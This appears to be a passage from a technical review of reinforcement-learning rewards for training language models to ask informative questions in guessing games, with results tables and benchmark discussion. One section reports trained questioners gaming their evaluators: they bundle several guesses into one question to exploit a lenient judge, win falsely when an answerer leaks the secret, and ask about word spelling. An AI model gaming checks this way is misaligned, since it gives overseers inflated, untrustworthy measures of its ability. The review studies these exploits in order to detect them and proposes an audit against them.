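The comparison is approximate because the games have usually diverged by the third question. One questioner may already know that the secret is a fruit while another is still asking whether it is alive.

### What clipping at zero changes

The max in the formula means that a question which lowers the belief earns zero instead of a negative reward. Without it, the belief rewards in a game would add up to something very simple. Each belief in the middle of the game appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the ends:

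sum of ΔBelief = log(last belief) − log(first belief)

If negative rewards are clipped to zero, a questioner could in principle raise its total reward by confusing itself and then recovering, which it could not do with unclipped rewards. For example, if the belief goes from 0.01 to 0.005 and back to 0.01, the unclipped rewards are −0.69 and +0.69, which sum to zero, while the clipped rewards are 0 and 0.69.

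This follows from the formula, but Auzina and colleagues do not report that it happened. The incentive is also weaker than the total suggests. After weighting, the recovery earns 0.069, compared with 2 for a win. And since each question is compared only with others at the same turn, the question that caused the fall gets no credit for the recovery and scores lower than any question that raised the belief. The drawback of this comparison is that a question that reveals little by itself but makes the next one much better gets no credit for the later gain, except through the outcome of the game.

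The researchers clip the ΔBelief reward because clipping worked better than the alternatives they tried. Raw values ranged from about −22 to 24, and large negative ones could outweigh the reward for winning. Compressing all values into a narrow range also did worse, because it removed useful differences. Restricting the reward to positive values and rescaling them worked nearly as well as plain clipping.

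Of the weights they tried, 0.1 gave the best results on the validation secrets. Training was also stable at 0.05 but collapsed at 0.5 and above. At 0.5, a single extreme jump in belief would be worth 12 points, six times as much as winning.

### Results on held-out secrets

The table shows how often each questioner won within 20 questions. Each model played eight games per secret, with a language model as answerer.

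| Training | 1.7B model: games won | 1.7B: secrets guessed at least once in 8 games | 4B model: games won | 4B: secrets guessed at least once in 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 9.97% | 32.03% | 13.34% | 36.87% |
| Then StarPO | 16.54% | 45.73% | 24.36% | 59.12% |
| Then ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 53.10% | 33.72% | 63.97% |

The paper's appendix gives 35.65% instead of 33.72% for the larger model, without explaining the difference. With either figure, ΔBelief-RL leads StarPO by more than 9 percentage points, far more than the variation between repeated evaluations. The lead shrinks to about 5 points when a secret counts as guessed after at least one win in eight games. A good part of the advantage therefore comes from winning more reliably on secrets that both models can sometimes guess.

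The comparison with StarPO is fairly careful. Auzina and colleagues tuned the baseline separately, and gave it the same rewards for winning and efficiency as ΔBelief-RL. A higher learning rate alone raised the larger baseline from 20.21% to 24.36%. But ΔBelief-RL differs from the baseline in both its belief reward and its turn-by-turn advantages, and the table does not show how much each contributed. In a further test on the training secrets, the model did best with all parts of the reward included.

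During training, ΔBelief-RL also reduced repeated questions and shortened games faster than StarPO did. The 4-billion-parameter model's belief in the secret rose more over a game after training with ΔBelief-RL than after training with StarPO. The researchers saw no such difference in the smaller model, although its win rate had more than doubled. Either the belief measure is too crude for a model of that size, or the model improved in a way the measure does not capture.

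With a limit of 50 questions instead of 20, the larger model's lead over StarPO grew to 26 points. This is good evidence that the larger model's strategy does not depend on the limit used in training. But all these scores count a question as a win if it mentions the secret in a list of examples, so some of the gain may come from longer lists.

Reading a probability takes little computation compared with writing a question, but ΔBelief-RL needs a single correct answer whose probability it can read. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding belief in one reference answer could narrow a model's output on tasks with several good solutions. A traveller might be equally happy in Seville or Palermo, but if the developer had written down Seville, evidence for Palermo would not count as progress.

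Other researchers have used nearly the same reward for models that look things up. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes an existing method, IGPO, which rewards each search by how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer. *CIGPO* (2026) does this for models that read evidence over several turns, but measures the probability with a frozen copy of the model. Because the copy doesn't change during training, the model can't raise its reward merely by changing how it responds to the prompt used to measure the probability. But a question can be informative for the frozen copy and tell the trained model nothing new, or the other way round.

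### Questions that earn nothing at once

A developer can also take the rewards that a task already provides at each turn and spread them over the conversation. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, compared several ways of doing this with simulated users, in tasks that ranged from travel planning to persuasion. Suppose a questioner asks three useful questions and names the secret on its fourth turn, and only the fourth turn earns a reward. With a discount of 0.8 per turn, chosen here for illustration, the schemes give:

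| Scheme | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: keep the original rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equalized: same value for every turn | equal | equal | equal | equal |
| Reward-to-go: add discounted later rewards | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Exponential: map rewards from 0–1 into 0.5–1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In a guessing game, a question that halves the candidates brings no immediate reward, although the final guess depends on it. Training with a naive scheme that gave such questions no credit quickly led the model to stop asking them.

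Qian and colleagues separately varied how they scored the whole conversation. A plain sum gives the game above a score of 1 regardless of its length. A discounted sum gives it 0.51 and would give a win on the second turn 0.8, so it favors faster success. This choice made a larger difference than how they assigned credit to each turn. With equal credit for every turn, switching from the plain to the discounted sum raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.508 to 0.565, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.466 to 0.527. Reward-to-go and exponential credit, each combined with the discounted sum, produced scores between those two averages for both models.

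In these experiments, elaborate turn rewards did no better than equal ones, but they seem to have helped Auzina and colleagues a great deal. The two studies differ in their tasks and also in the information their rewards carry. Reward-to-go depends only on how soon a success follows, so an irrelevant question just before the winning guess earns more than a very good one at the start. The exponential scheme gives 0.5 to every question without an immediate reward, good or bad. ΔBelief depends on what the model learned from the answer. Qian and colleagues conclude that simple rules of thumb can mislead and that better turn rewards would have to reflect what each turn contributed.

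They also found that models trained first on demonstrations kept improving during reinforcement learning, while models without them levelled off early. It is probably worth training a small questioner on demonstrations before using any of these rewards.

### Rewards without a known answer

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward useful questions without a reference answer. InfoPO, short for information-driven policy optimization, measures whether the user's reply changed what the model did next. Suppose a travel assistant asks who is coming, hears that the user is bringing a four-year-old, and then searches for hotels with a children's pool. The program calculates how probable that exact search was given the reply. It then replaces the reply with the words "No information found." and calculates the probability again. The turn reward is the average difference in log probability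 per piece of text:

reward = average of [log probability with the reply − log probability without it]

If the averages are −0.4 with the reply and −1.3 without it, the question's reward is 0.9. If the assistant instead asks whether the user wants a nice hotel and hears "yes", it will probably run the same search it would have run anyway, so the reward is about zero. The program scores text that the model has already written, so it does not have to generate new conversations.

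InfoPO adds this to the ordinary outcome reward. The two parts have separate advantages, and a gate sets the weight of the information part according to how much the outcomes vary within a group:

weight = β × σ(−standard deviation of outcomes / T)

When β and T are both 0.5, as in some of the experiments, the information reward has a weight of 0.25 if all attempts at a task end the same way. If two of five attempts succeed, scoring 1 each while the rest score 0, the weight falls to about 0.14. The information reward therefore counts most when the outcomes provide no guidance, which was common at the start of training. In two of the three test suites, all five attempts at a task ended the same way in 31–42% of groups. In the third, which simulates customer support over as many as 50 turns, the share was 76–81%.

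Kong and colleagues trained two small models on simulated users without any demonstrations. Averaged over all three suites, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.481 with InfoPO, 0.416 with the UserRL method and 0.407 with the method from *RAGEN*. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.455, 0.395 and 0.410. On a guessing task held out of training, the smaller model scored 0.542 with InfoPO and 0.520 with UserRL. That task has only 41 test cases, so the difference is about one case.

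The information reward was not enough by itself. Without the outcome reward, the larger model scored only 0.312, and the smaller one scored 0.319, slightly below its score before training. This is to be expected, since a question earns the information reward even when the reply changes the next action for the worse, as when a misleading answer leads the assistant to search for the wrong kind of hotel.

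The researchers checked how often the reward went to the right questions. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards, 58.8% were questions about specific details the task required, and 12.4% were general open questions. Long replies did not earn much more than short ones. Without the gate, the model asked general questions much more often and conversations became longer. Raising β to 2 also hurt performance, so the information reward needs to be balanced carefully with the outcome reward, as in ΔBelief-RL.

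Kong and colleagues support the reward with two theorems. The first states that the reward's expected value equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof compares the model's behavior after the actual reply with its average behavior over all possible replies. The program replaces that average with a fixed placeholder, so the equality holds only approximately in practice. Four placeholders gave similar values, which suggests that the wording matters little but does not test the approximation.

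The second theorem sets a minimum for the total information reward a model must collect over a conversation to identify the user's intent. For 1,000 equally likely intents and a 90% success rate, the minimum is 8.5 bits. Reaching it does not guarantee success, because the model may have collected information about the wrong things.

InfoPO made training take about 1.63 times as long on average, mostly because the program has to process long conversations again with the replies removed. For a guessing game, where the secret is known, ΔBelief-RL is more direct because it rewards movement towards the right answer rather than any movement. Kong and colleagues did not compare the two. InfoPO is more attractive when a developer moves from guessing games to travel booking, because it can score a question about the trip even if nobody has written down the ideal booking. It still needs some way to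 judge the final booking.

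## How a model can win the game without learning to ask well

If the judge is too lenient or the answerer gives too much away, a questioner can win more games after training without asking better questions. This is not visible from the win rate alone, but published games and instructions show several ways it can happen.

### Several guesses in one question

In the Twenty Questions environment of Auzina and colleagues, any mention of the secret wins the game, so the questioner they trained with ΔBelief-RL learned to add examples to its questions. It asks whether the word is a vegetable, "such as, carrot, onion or potato", and wins at once if the secret is any of the three. If the answer is "yes" and the game continues, the secret is another vegetable, probably a less familiar one. The researchers call this the optimal policy for their environment. They told the answerer to reject a turn that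 contains several questions, but their rule allows a list of examples inside one question.

A questioner that names three candidates in each of its 20 questions tests 60 candidates, rather than the 20 it would test by naming one at a time. If the secret is one of 1,000 equally likely words and the questioner only guesses, this raises its chance of winning from 2% to 6%. A question about vegetables also rules out just as many words when it includes examples.

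The honeycrisp game from the previous section shows the habit. In each question from the fifth to the ninth, the questioner names four plants, such as oak, pine, maple and apple trees. In the nineteenth, it asks whether the fruit is "a honeycrisp apple, or a McIntosh apple, or a cider apple", and the answerer declares the game finished. If the rules had required a single final guess, the answerer would have said "yes", and the questioner would have had one turn left to choose among three apples, with about a one in three chance of winning.

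This affects comparisons with larger models. The 4-billion-parameter questioner easily beat DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, which won only 9% of its test games, and Auzina and colleagues take this as support for specialized training. But the larger models had never trained in this environment, and the questioner's instructions do not mention that examples count as guesses. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from the smaller model having learned this quirk of the judge, though this is an inference and the published scores do not show how large that part is. The comparison with StarPO is fairer because both models trained under the same rule and could have learned to exploit it.

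Bundled guesses are unlikely to explain all the improvement. When Auzina and colleagues tested their models on Guess My City, they added software checks against asking several questions in one turn or proposing several cities at once. The larger model still beat StarPO by 12.6 percentage points. But in one printed game, the questioner still lists several cities in its first question, asking whether the city is a major international one, "like New York, London, or Paris". The winning question names only one city, so the check evidently applies to the final guess and not to examples in earlier questions.

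A more reliable fix is to apply the strict rule during training too. In Huang and colleagues' game, asking a question and making a final guess are separate moves, so a name in a question cannot end the game. Their answerer can also reply "pass" if a question is ambiguous or only partly true. "Pass" would be a suitable reply to the eighth question in the honeycrisp game, which gives tomato as an example of a leafy vegetable.

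### Wins granted by mistake

Tajwar and colleagues use the term "environment hacking" for games in which the language model that runs the environment gives wrong feedback or announces a false win. Some of these errors come from the model's instructions. In their murder mystery, the model has to reply "Goal reached" when the detective makes a final accusation, even a wrong one, and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, has to catch the false wins. Auzina and colleagues rewrote the instruction so that the accusation must also name the real culprit.

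To check how well the second judge worked, Tajwar and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen wins from the four games in which a language model gives the answers. Three of the wins (1.5%) were false. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 4.3%, and it may differ from game to game.

In the printed example of a false win, the secret is the Cuban city of Camagüey. The questioner guesses Santiago de Cuba, and the answerer says the guess is wrong and the city was Camagüey. The questioner then says it should have guessed Camagüey, and the judge accepts this as a win. The judge's printed instructions help explain the mistake. They include only the questioner's latest message and tell the judge to check whether it names the right city without asking for the name directly. Repeating a leaked name meets both conditions. Even a much better judge would probably miss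 the leak without seeing the answerer's reply, but a simple program could search every reply for the secret's name.

For Twenty Questions, Tajwar and colleagues' program accepts only "yes", "no" and "Goal reached" from the answerer, so the answerer cannot leak a name. They found that the more powerful GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4o-mini, and they never saw it reveal a secret. They kept GPT-4o-mini because of their budget, since model calls for the whole project already cost about $20,000.

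A judge can also be too generous about what counts as a solution. In a customer-service example, a refrigerator is beeping because its door is slightly open. In one message, the questioner asks about the temperature settings and whether the doors are closed properly. The judge is instructed to check only whether the message would solve the problem, so it would probably accept this one. A questioner could win many such games by listing the usual causes.

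False wins may harm training more than one would expect from a rate of 1.5%. PAPRIKA ranks the win with the fewest turns highest, so a game in which the answerer wrongly announces a win on turn 3 beats a real win on turn 10. In live reinforcement learning, the questioner can also learn which messages trigger the error and use them more often. There is no direct evidence here for either effect, but both are good reasons to check the games actually used for training, including those from late in a run.

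### Answerers that give hints or contradict themselves

In Guess My City, Auzina and colleagues tell the answerer to be as informative as possible and to add information whenever it rejects a guess. This makes even poor questions useful. In the game about Ujjain, the questioner trained with ΔBelief-RL asks whether the city is in Karnataka, which is the wrong state. The answerer says no, but adds that the city is associated with the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival, and with the Mahakaleshwar temple, which is in Ujjain. The questioner names the city in its next question.

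The model trained with StarPO also gets a hint it did not ask for. When it asks about Kerala, another wrong state, it learns that the city is near the river Kshipra, which flows through Ujjain. It then needs six more questions to find the right state. The two games took 9 and 16 turns, and the difference depends partly on how well each model used such hints. Using them well is a useful skill because real people also volunteer information, but it is different from asking good questions.

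The answerer is giving hints if its answers include facts the questioner did not ask for. Restricting it to "yes", "no" and "unclear" removes these hints. If the game allows open questions, the developer can tell the answerer to address only what the questioner asked, and have another model flag replies that go further.

Contradictory answers cause the opposite problem, because they can make good questions useless. In the customer-service conversation about the shaking car, the customer changes the car's make nine times in 20 answers. When asked about a Honda, the customer nearly always says the car is a Toyota, and when asked about particular Toyotas, the customer usually says it is a Honda. Auzina and colleagues say that models trained with StarPO often got sidetracked by irrelevant details, as the questioner did here. But the customer kept suggesting new makes to ask about, so the conversation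 is weak evidence about the questioner.

A program can catch many contradictions if it keeps track of which candidates are still possible. In the consistency test by Badola and colleagues, the program counts an answer as a contradiction if the answerer:

- says "yes" to a category whose members it has already ruled out;
- says "no" to a category that contains every remaining word;
- rejects the only word left;
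- accepts a word that it has already ruled out.

In 15% of its guesses at the secret, the program deliberately picks a word that is already ruled out. A developer could run the same test on an answerer before using it for training.

### Questions about the name

A questioner can also split a list of candidates by asking about their names rather than what they are like. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Game of Thought*, found that GPT-4.1 sometimes asked whether the item's name began with a letter from A to M, or whether it was longer than seven characters. The two mathematicians used a similar trick on Polish television. It works on a list of words, but a traveller looking for a hotel can't answer such questions without already knowing which hotel they want.

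Cui and colleagues were looking for a way to plan questions that works well even for the hardest secret, and they did not train a model. Many planning methods assume that all secrets are equally likely and try to gain as much information as possible on average. Game of Thought instead assumes that an opponent picks the secret to make the game last as long as possible.

Their simplest example has three items and three questions, each of which singles out a different item. If the questioner always asks the questions in the same order, the opponent can choose an item that takes two questions to identify. If the questioner picks its first question at random, it has a one-in-three chance of identifying the item immediately. The expected number of questions is then

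1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 ≈ 1.67

whichever item the opponent chooses.

For longer lists, a language model proposes three questions and sorts the remaining items by their answers. It repeats this for each possible answer until it has looked three questions ahead. The program estimates how many more questions each branch would need by taking log₂ of the number of items left. It then treats the tree as a game between the questioner and the opponent, and calculates how often the questioner should ask each of the three opening questions. It picks one at random with those probabilities and repeats the process after the answer.

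Using GPT-4.1 and 136 common items, Cui and colleagues' planner needed 10.2 questions for the hardest item. A planner that maximized expected information gain needed 11, and GPT-4.1 without planning needed 13.8. In simulated medical diagnosis, their planner needed 12.2 questions, compared with 13 for the information-gain planner. These results assume an answerer that never makes a mistake. In earlier attempts with a separate answerer, wrong answers often eliminated the true item and forced a restart, so the researchers used the planner's own sorting of the items as the answers. This prevents contradictions but hides factual errors, because the planner and the answerer share them.

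The questions about names appeared occasionally in Twenty Questions, mainly from GPT-4.1, when the prompt told the model to split the items as evenly as possible. Cui and colleagues did not see them in medical diagnosis or car repair, perhaps because those prompts gave the model the role of a doctor or mechanic. For their main experiments, they wrote a "natural" prompt that told the model to avoid such questions. The table shows how many questions the hardest item took with each prompt.

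| Model and method | 136 items: even-split prompt | 136 items: natural prompt | 128 items: even-split prompt | 128 items: natural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no planning | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4.1, Game of Thought | 9.4 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, no planning | 11.9 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Game of Thought | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.8 |

Games were usually longer with the natural prompt, but questions about names are probably only part of the reason. The natural prompt also drops the instruction to split the items evenly. Qwen without planning needed 4.6 more questions on the 128-item list, even though it was not the main source of questions about names.

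This evidence comes from prompted models, so the idea that training may produce the same habit is a conjecture, though a plausible one for rewards based on information gain. The reward used by Kriz and colleagues, for example, depends only on how the possible answers divide a fixed list of candidates. A question about the alphabet that halves the list would earn as much as a question about what the thing is for that also halves it. The easiest fix is to have the answerer reject questions about the name's spelling or length. A developer could also give the answerer only a description of the secret and show the name only to the judge.

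### Habits that may bother a user

Other habits work well in the game and become a problem only with a user. One is a preference for closed questions, which researchers' transcripts already show. Auzina and colleagues penalize anything other than a yes/no question in Twenty Questions. Guess My City and customer service allow open questions, yet in the printed games their trained questioner starts every question with "Is". It asks the owner of the shaking car ten such questions, on topics from the type of fuel to the engine mount, but never asks what the owner has noticed.

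The models trained with StarPO or only on demonstrations do the same in these two tasks, so the habit probably comes from the game or the demonstrations, not from the belief reward. A clear instruction may be enough to change it. In another test, a simulated user wants help with a budget, and the prompt requires open questions. In the one conversation printed for each model, the ΔBelief-RL model asks open questions about income, goals and savings, while the StarPO model still asks yes/no questions. These single conversations are only illustrations.

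Some questions also ask two things at once. The questioner asks the car's owner whether the oil is low or dirty "and has it been changed recently". A bare "no" would be hard to interpret. Auzina and colleagues checked for multiple questions in this task because they consider them confusing for customers, but the check evidently missed some.

There is less reason to think that these models always use all the questions they are allowed. Auzina et al. and Tajwar et al. both favored short wins in training, and their models then finished in fewer turns. A model trained without that pressure might well ask too many questions, but this is conjecture. Game of Thought comes closer to the problem because it is designed to keep asking until only one item is left. That makes sense for diagnosing a dangerous disease but would be tedious for choosing a film.

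These experiments also don't measure how much any of this annoys people, because the questions were answered by language models, which do not lose patience as customers do.

### A short audit

A developer can look for most of these problems in a few hundred games on held-out secrets:

1. Score the questioner with strict final guesses. It has to announce each guess and name one candidate, and a program checks the name. Every model in the comparison should know this rule, including larger models that have not trained on the game. If the trained model's lead shrinks sharply, much of it came from the lenient judge.
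2. Use a second answerer from a different model family, and search its replies for the secret. The strict judge should stay in place, because bundled guesses work just as well with a new answerer if the rule is still lenient.
3. Read the transcripts, including some from late in training. If 200 randomly chosen wins contain no false ones, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. Losses are worth reading too, since contradictory answers may have caused them.
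4. Count the candidates named in each question, before and after training. An average that rises from one to three or four is a strong sign of bundled guesses. A program can do most of the counting with a list of common nouns, and can flag questions about letters or word length at the same time.

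## Measuring the quality of the questions

A strict judge prevents false wins, but even a genuine win is weak evidence of good questions. The questioner may have guessed luckily, or it may know which secrets are common. Sometimes a questioner asks excellent questions but misreads the answers and loses. The win rate reflects all of these factors, so a developer who wants to improve the questions has to measure their quality separately.

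Prior knowledge can account for most of a score. A model can often pass the medical test MediQ without asking anything. When Huang and colleagues also gave the model the complete patient information, its score rose by only 22 to 28 percentage points, which is roughly the most that good questions could have added. Their own benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, came out in August 2026 and has 9,006 tasks in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, including Twenty Questions. In the logic, mathematics and biology tasks, a program separately checks what the model has found out and what it answers.

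### When a model knows enough

Suppose the secret is an animal that can swim, and the only candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. The questioner may ask about three facts:

| | Has gills | Has feathers | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | no | depends on the species |
| Dolphin | no | no | no |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
| Turtle | no | no | yes |

A set of facts is sufficient if learning them would identify the animal, whatever the answers are. The three facts together are sufficient, but no two of them are. Without knowing whether the animal lays eggs, for instance, the questioner could not tell a dolphin from a turtle. *k* is the size of the smallest sufficient set, so here *k* is 3.

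Some animals need fewer questions. A "yes" to gills identifies the shark at once, so *k* is a worst case. Huang and colleagues name the penguin as the animal that needs all three facts, but its feathers alone would identify it, so the turtle is a better example. *k* also depends on which facts the questioner may ask about. Two other questions, whether the animal is cold-blooded and whether it ever comes ashore, would separate all four.

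Final sufficiency scores a finished conversation 1 if the answers leave only one possible target and 0 if they leave more, regardless of what the model then says. Huang and colleagues use it for their logic, mathematics and gene-regulation tasks, where a program can work out what follows from the answers. They do not use it for Twenty Questions, because players make up their own questions and *k* has no fixed value.

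The logic tasks show why the separate score is useful. The model gets a few facts about a woman named Alice and rules like Huang and colleagues' example that anyone both jittery and worried is pleasant. It then has to find out whether Alice is, say, pleasant. Each problem has one version where the answer is yes and one where it is no. With three facts missing, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 67.5% of the tasks correctly but had collected enough information in only 40.5%. A model that was right whenever it had enough information and guessed at random otherwise would score about 70%, so many of the correct answers were probably guesses.

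### Scoring the questions in Twenty Questions

For Twenty Questions, Huang and colleagues score each question by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty from its answer. They calculate the scores after the game, so the scores do not influence the players. The program starts with a list of candidates and treats them all as equally likely. The version with common animals, places, foods and objects has 405. A language model then labels each question "yes" or "no" for every candidate, or "pass" if there is no clear answer.

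After each real answer, the program updates its beliefs by multiplying the probability of each candidate by a weight:

- 0.98 if the candidate's label matches the answer;
- 0.50 if the candidate's label is "pass" and the answer was "yes" or "no";
- 0.02 if the label contradicts the answer.

It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A single wrong answer therefore makes the true secret much less likely but does not eliminate it. Allowing for errors also lowers the scores a little. By the paper's formula, a question that splits the candidates evenly between "yes" and "no" gains about 0.84 bits instead of 1.

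The last step is to divide by the uncertainty that remains:

normalized information gain = expected information gain / current entropy

The result is the share of the remaining uncertainty that the question is expected to remove. With 16 equally likely candidates and truthful answers, an even split removes 1 of 4 bits, or 25%. It removes 50% with four candidates and 100% with two. Late questions therefore score higher than equally well-chosen early ones. An even split of all 405 candidates, the best possible opening, scores 12%. A model's average depends partly on how far its games have progressed, so small differences between averages are hard to interpret.

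To check the measure against human judgment, the researchers picked 200 positions from real games and showed one annotator two possible next questions for each. The annotator saw the questions and the earlier answers, but not the secret or the scores. The annotator preferred the higher-scoring question in 153 cases (76.5%), compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 86.5% when the annotator was most confident. This supports the measure reasonably well, though with a single annotator we can't know how often two people would have agreed.

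The scores also depend on the model that labels the candidates. When the same model answered questions in the game, it agreed with a human on 91% of questions about common items and 93% about objects. Its printed instructions for labelling include the question and the candidates but not the earlier conversation, so it cannot properly label a question such as "Is it smaller than that?" Including the conversation might not be enough. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), people and language models answered questions in a version of Battleship. The models did much worse on questions that depended on context, while people's accuracy stayed about the same.

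*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) measures questions by the properties that the answers reveal, so it doesn't need a list of candidates. After each answer, a language model rates how strongly the answer supports properties such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", and a program calculates how much these ratings change the overall estimate of the object's properties. In 858 games, an increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a 43% reduction in expected game length. The score is especially helpful for lost games, which always last the full 50 turns, so their length doesn't show whether the questioner came close. However, the score also counts changes in the wrong direction after a misleading answer.

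Hutson and colleagues also found that allowing open questions made little difference by itself. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, still asked yes/no questions 94% of the time and won 39% of its games. When the researchers made it ask open questions, it won 97%.

### Good questions and wrong guesses

The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for 111 common secrets, with two models as answerer. The question score is the average normalized information gain.

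| Questioner | GPT-5-mini answers: question score | GPT-5-mini answers: secrets guessed | Qwen3-30B answers: question score | Qwen3-30B answers: secrets guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.5% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% | 47.7% | 16.8% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.3% | 42.3% | 22.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.7% | 27.9% | 15.4% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.6% | 22.5% | 16.9% | 20.7% |
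| gpt-oss-20B | 15.6% | 17.1% | 17.8% | 20.7% |

Models that asked better questions generally guessed more secrets, with some large exceptions. With Qwen3-30B as answerer, gpt-oss-20B had a slightly higher question score than Gemini 3 Flash but guessed fewer than half as many secrets. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini are a weaker exception. With one answerer, their question scores were nearly equal and their win rates differed by 12 percentage points, but with the other answerer the difference in win rates disappeared. Each win rate is based on 111 games and has a standard error of almost 5 points.

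The answerer's mistakes probably explain few of the losses. One check compared GPT-5-mini's answers with those of two stronger models on 1,669 turns where the stronger models agreed on a definite "yes" or "no". GPT-5-mini gave the same answer on 99.9% of them. The questioner lost 72% of the 111 games, but only one game contained an identifiable wrong answer. The check leaves out the questions on which the stronger models disagreed, which are probably the hardest to answer.

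The best evidence that the final guess requires a separate skill comes from a test in which several models read the same finished dialogue, from a game they did not play, and try to name the secret. Since the questions and answers are identical, any difference in accuracy must come from how the models use the answers. Stronger models identified the secret more often. They may reason better or know more about the candidates, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

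A model can learn to ask informative questions without learning to use the answers well. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) wrote a program that tracks probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate it. In the Movie Recommendation task of Badola and colleagues, a model that copied only the program's questions and final choices gathered much of the information but often failed to turn it into a good recommendation.

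The model did much better when Li and colleagues also trained it to write down its estimate of the user's tastes after each answer, and a score for every film before choosing one. Its recommendations then averaged 0.10 on a scale where 0 is the user's favorite film and 0.5 is a random pick, compared with 0.50 before training. Writing down beliefs hardly mattered in a puzzle about hidden circuits, where the answers make up most of the solution. The model solved 93% of those puzzles when it wrote down its beliefs, compared with 92% when it didn't.

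Many of the Twenty Questions games that Huang and colleagues ran went wrong near the end, where uncertainty levelled off. Separating two kinds of kitchen tool takes more specific knowledge than separating living from non-living things. Later questions also more often had no clear "yes" or "no" answer for the remaining candidates. This did not always hurt the stronger models, which could apparently learn from a "pass" too.

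The researchers also examined four games that the small model Qwen3-4B lost. In one, the answers had shown that the secret was something like a bear, but the model went back to candidates that did not fit. In another, it kept asking about materials and chemistry when it should have asked what the object was for. A better final guess would not have helped much in the second game, because the model had been asking about the wrong properties.

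### Underestimating what is missing

The structured tasks, such as the logic puzzles, allow a more exact diagnosis because the researchers know which facts are missing. In one test, models had to say how many more facts they would need, from none to four. They nearly always noticed that something was missing, wrongly answering "none" for fewer than 1% of the problems, but they were much worse at judging how much. GPT-5 gave the right number in 94% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 26% with three. With two missing facts, models on average underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

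The models usually chose the wrong set of missing facts when there were two or more, even if the researchers told them the number. Once they had all the facts, most of the models answered at least 80% of the tasks correctly, so the logic itself was not the main obstacle.

Many models also stopped asking too soon. These results are for logic tasks with three missing facts:

| Model | Average turns | Had enough information | Answered correctly |
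|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5 | 85.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.7 | 56.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 40.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.7 | 27.5% | 61.8% |

The instructions had warned the models that the opening facts were insufficient and that they must not guess. When the researchers removed this warning, the share of tasks in which Qwen3-4B got enough information fell by another 14 points, while GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. Real requests rarely come with such a warning, so smaller models may stop asking even earlier in practice.

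In a further test, the program rejected any answer that came before the third question. This raised the share of sufficient conversations from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 56.0% to 65.7% for Qwen3-4B, but had little effect on two stronger models. Some of the failures came from stopping early rather than from being unable to find the right questions. However, the rejection also signaled to the model that it was missing something, so it did more than delay the answer.

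GPT-5 kept asking after it had enough information in 82% of these tasks, which is harmless in a logic puzzle but could annoy a user. How often a model stops too early can vary with the task. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough information in only 38% of the logic tasks with three missing facts, but in 91% of a set of gene-regulation tasks with four.

A poor first question did relatively little harm. If the first question missed the needed facts but the second found one, most models ended up with enough information almost as often as if they had started well. Persistence mattered more on the harder tasks, where models that took more turns tended to do better. The order of the questions mattered in medicine, since one finding determines which test makes sense next. When three facts were missing and GPT-5-mini obtained all of them, it chose the right recommendation 82% of the time if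 it had asked in the order of the clinical guideline and 62% if it had not. The researchers did not assign the order at random, so harder cases may explain part of this gap.

Current models may score considerably better than those in the table. Stronger models were already available when the benchmark appeared, and the researchers used two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the answers.

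### How reasoning affects the questions

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, tested whether models ask better questions when they first write out their reasoning. They used a version of Guess My City with yes/no questions, a limit of 30 turns and the 40 largest cities in the world as secrets. Each questioner played three games for every city. After each answer, a separate model removed the cities that no longer fit, and the program calculated the information gain from the number left:

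information gain = log₂(cities before) − log₂(cities after)

Identifying one of 40 cities takes log₂ 40, or 5.32, bits of information. Unlike the scores of Huang and colleagues, this formula measures how much information the actual answer gave, so a lucky question can score well above 1 bit.

In half of the experiments, the questioner could see the list of remaining cities. This made the game easy, and every model won all its games except Qwen3-8B without reasoning, which won 77%. The differences were much larger when the questioner saw only the conversation:

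| Questioner | Reasoning | Games won | Average turns | Bits per turn | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 | 5.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after PAPRIKA | no | 78% | 17.2 | 0.40 | 5.14 |

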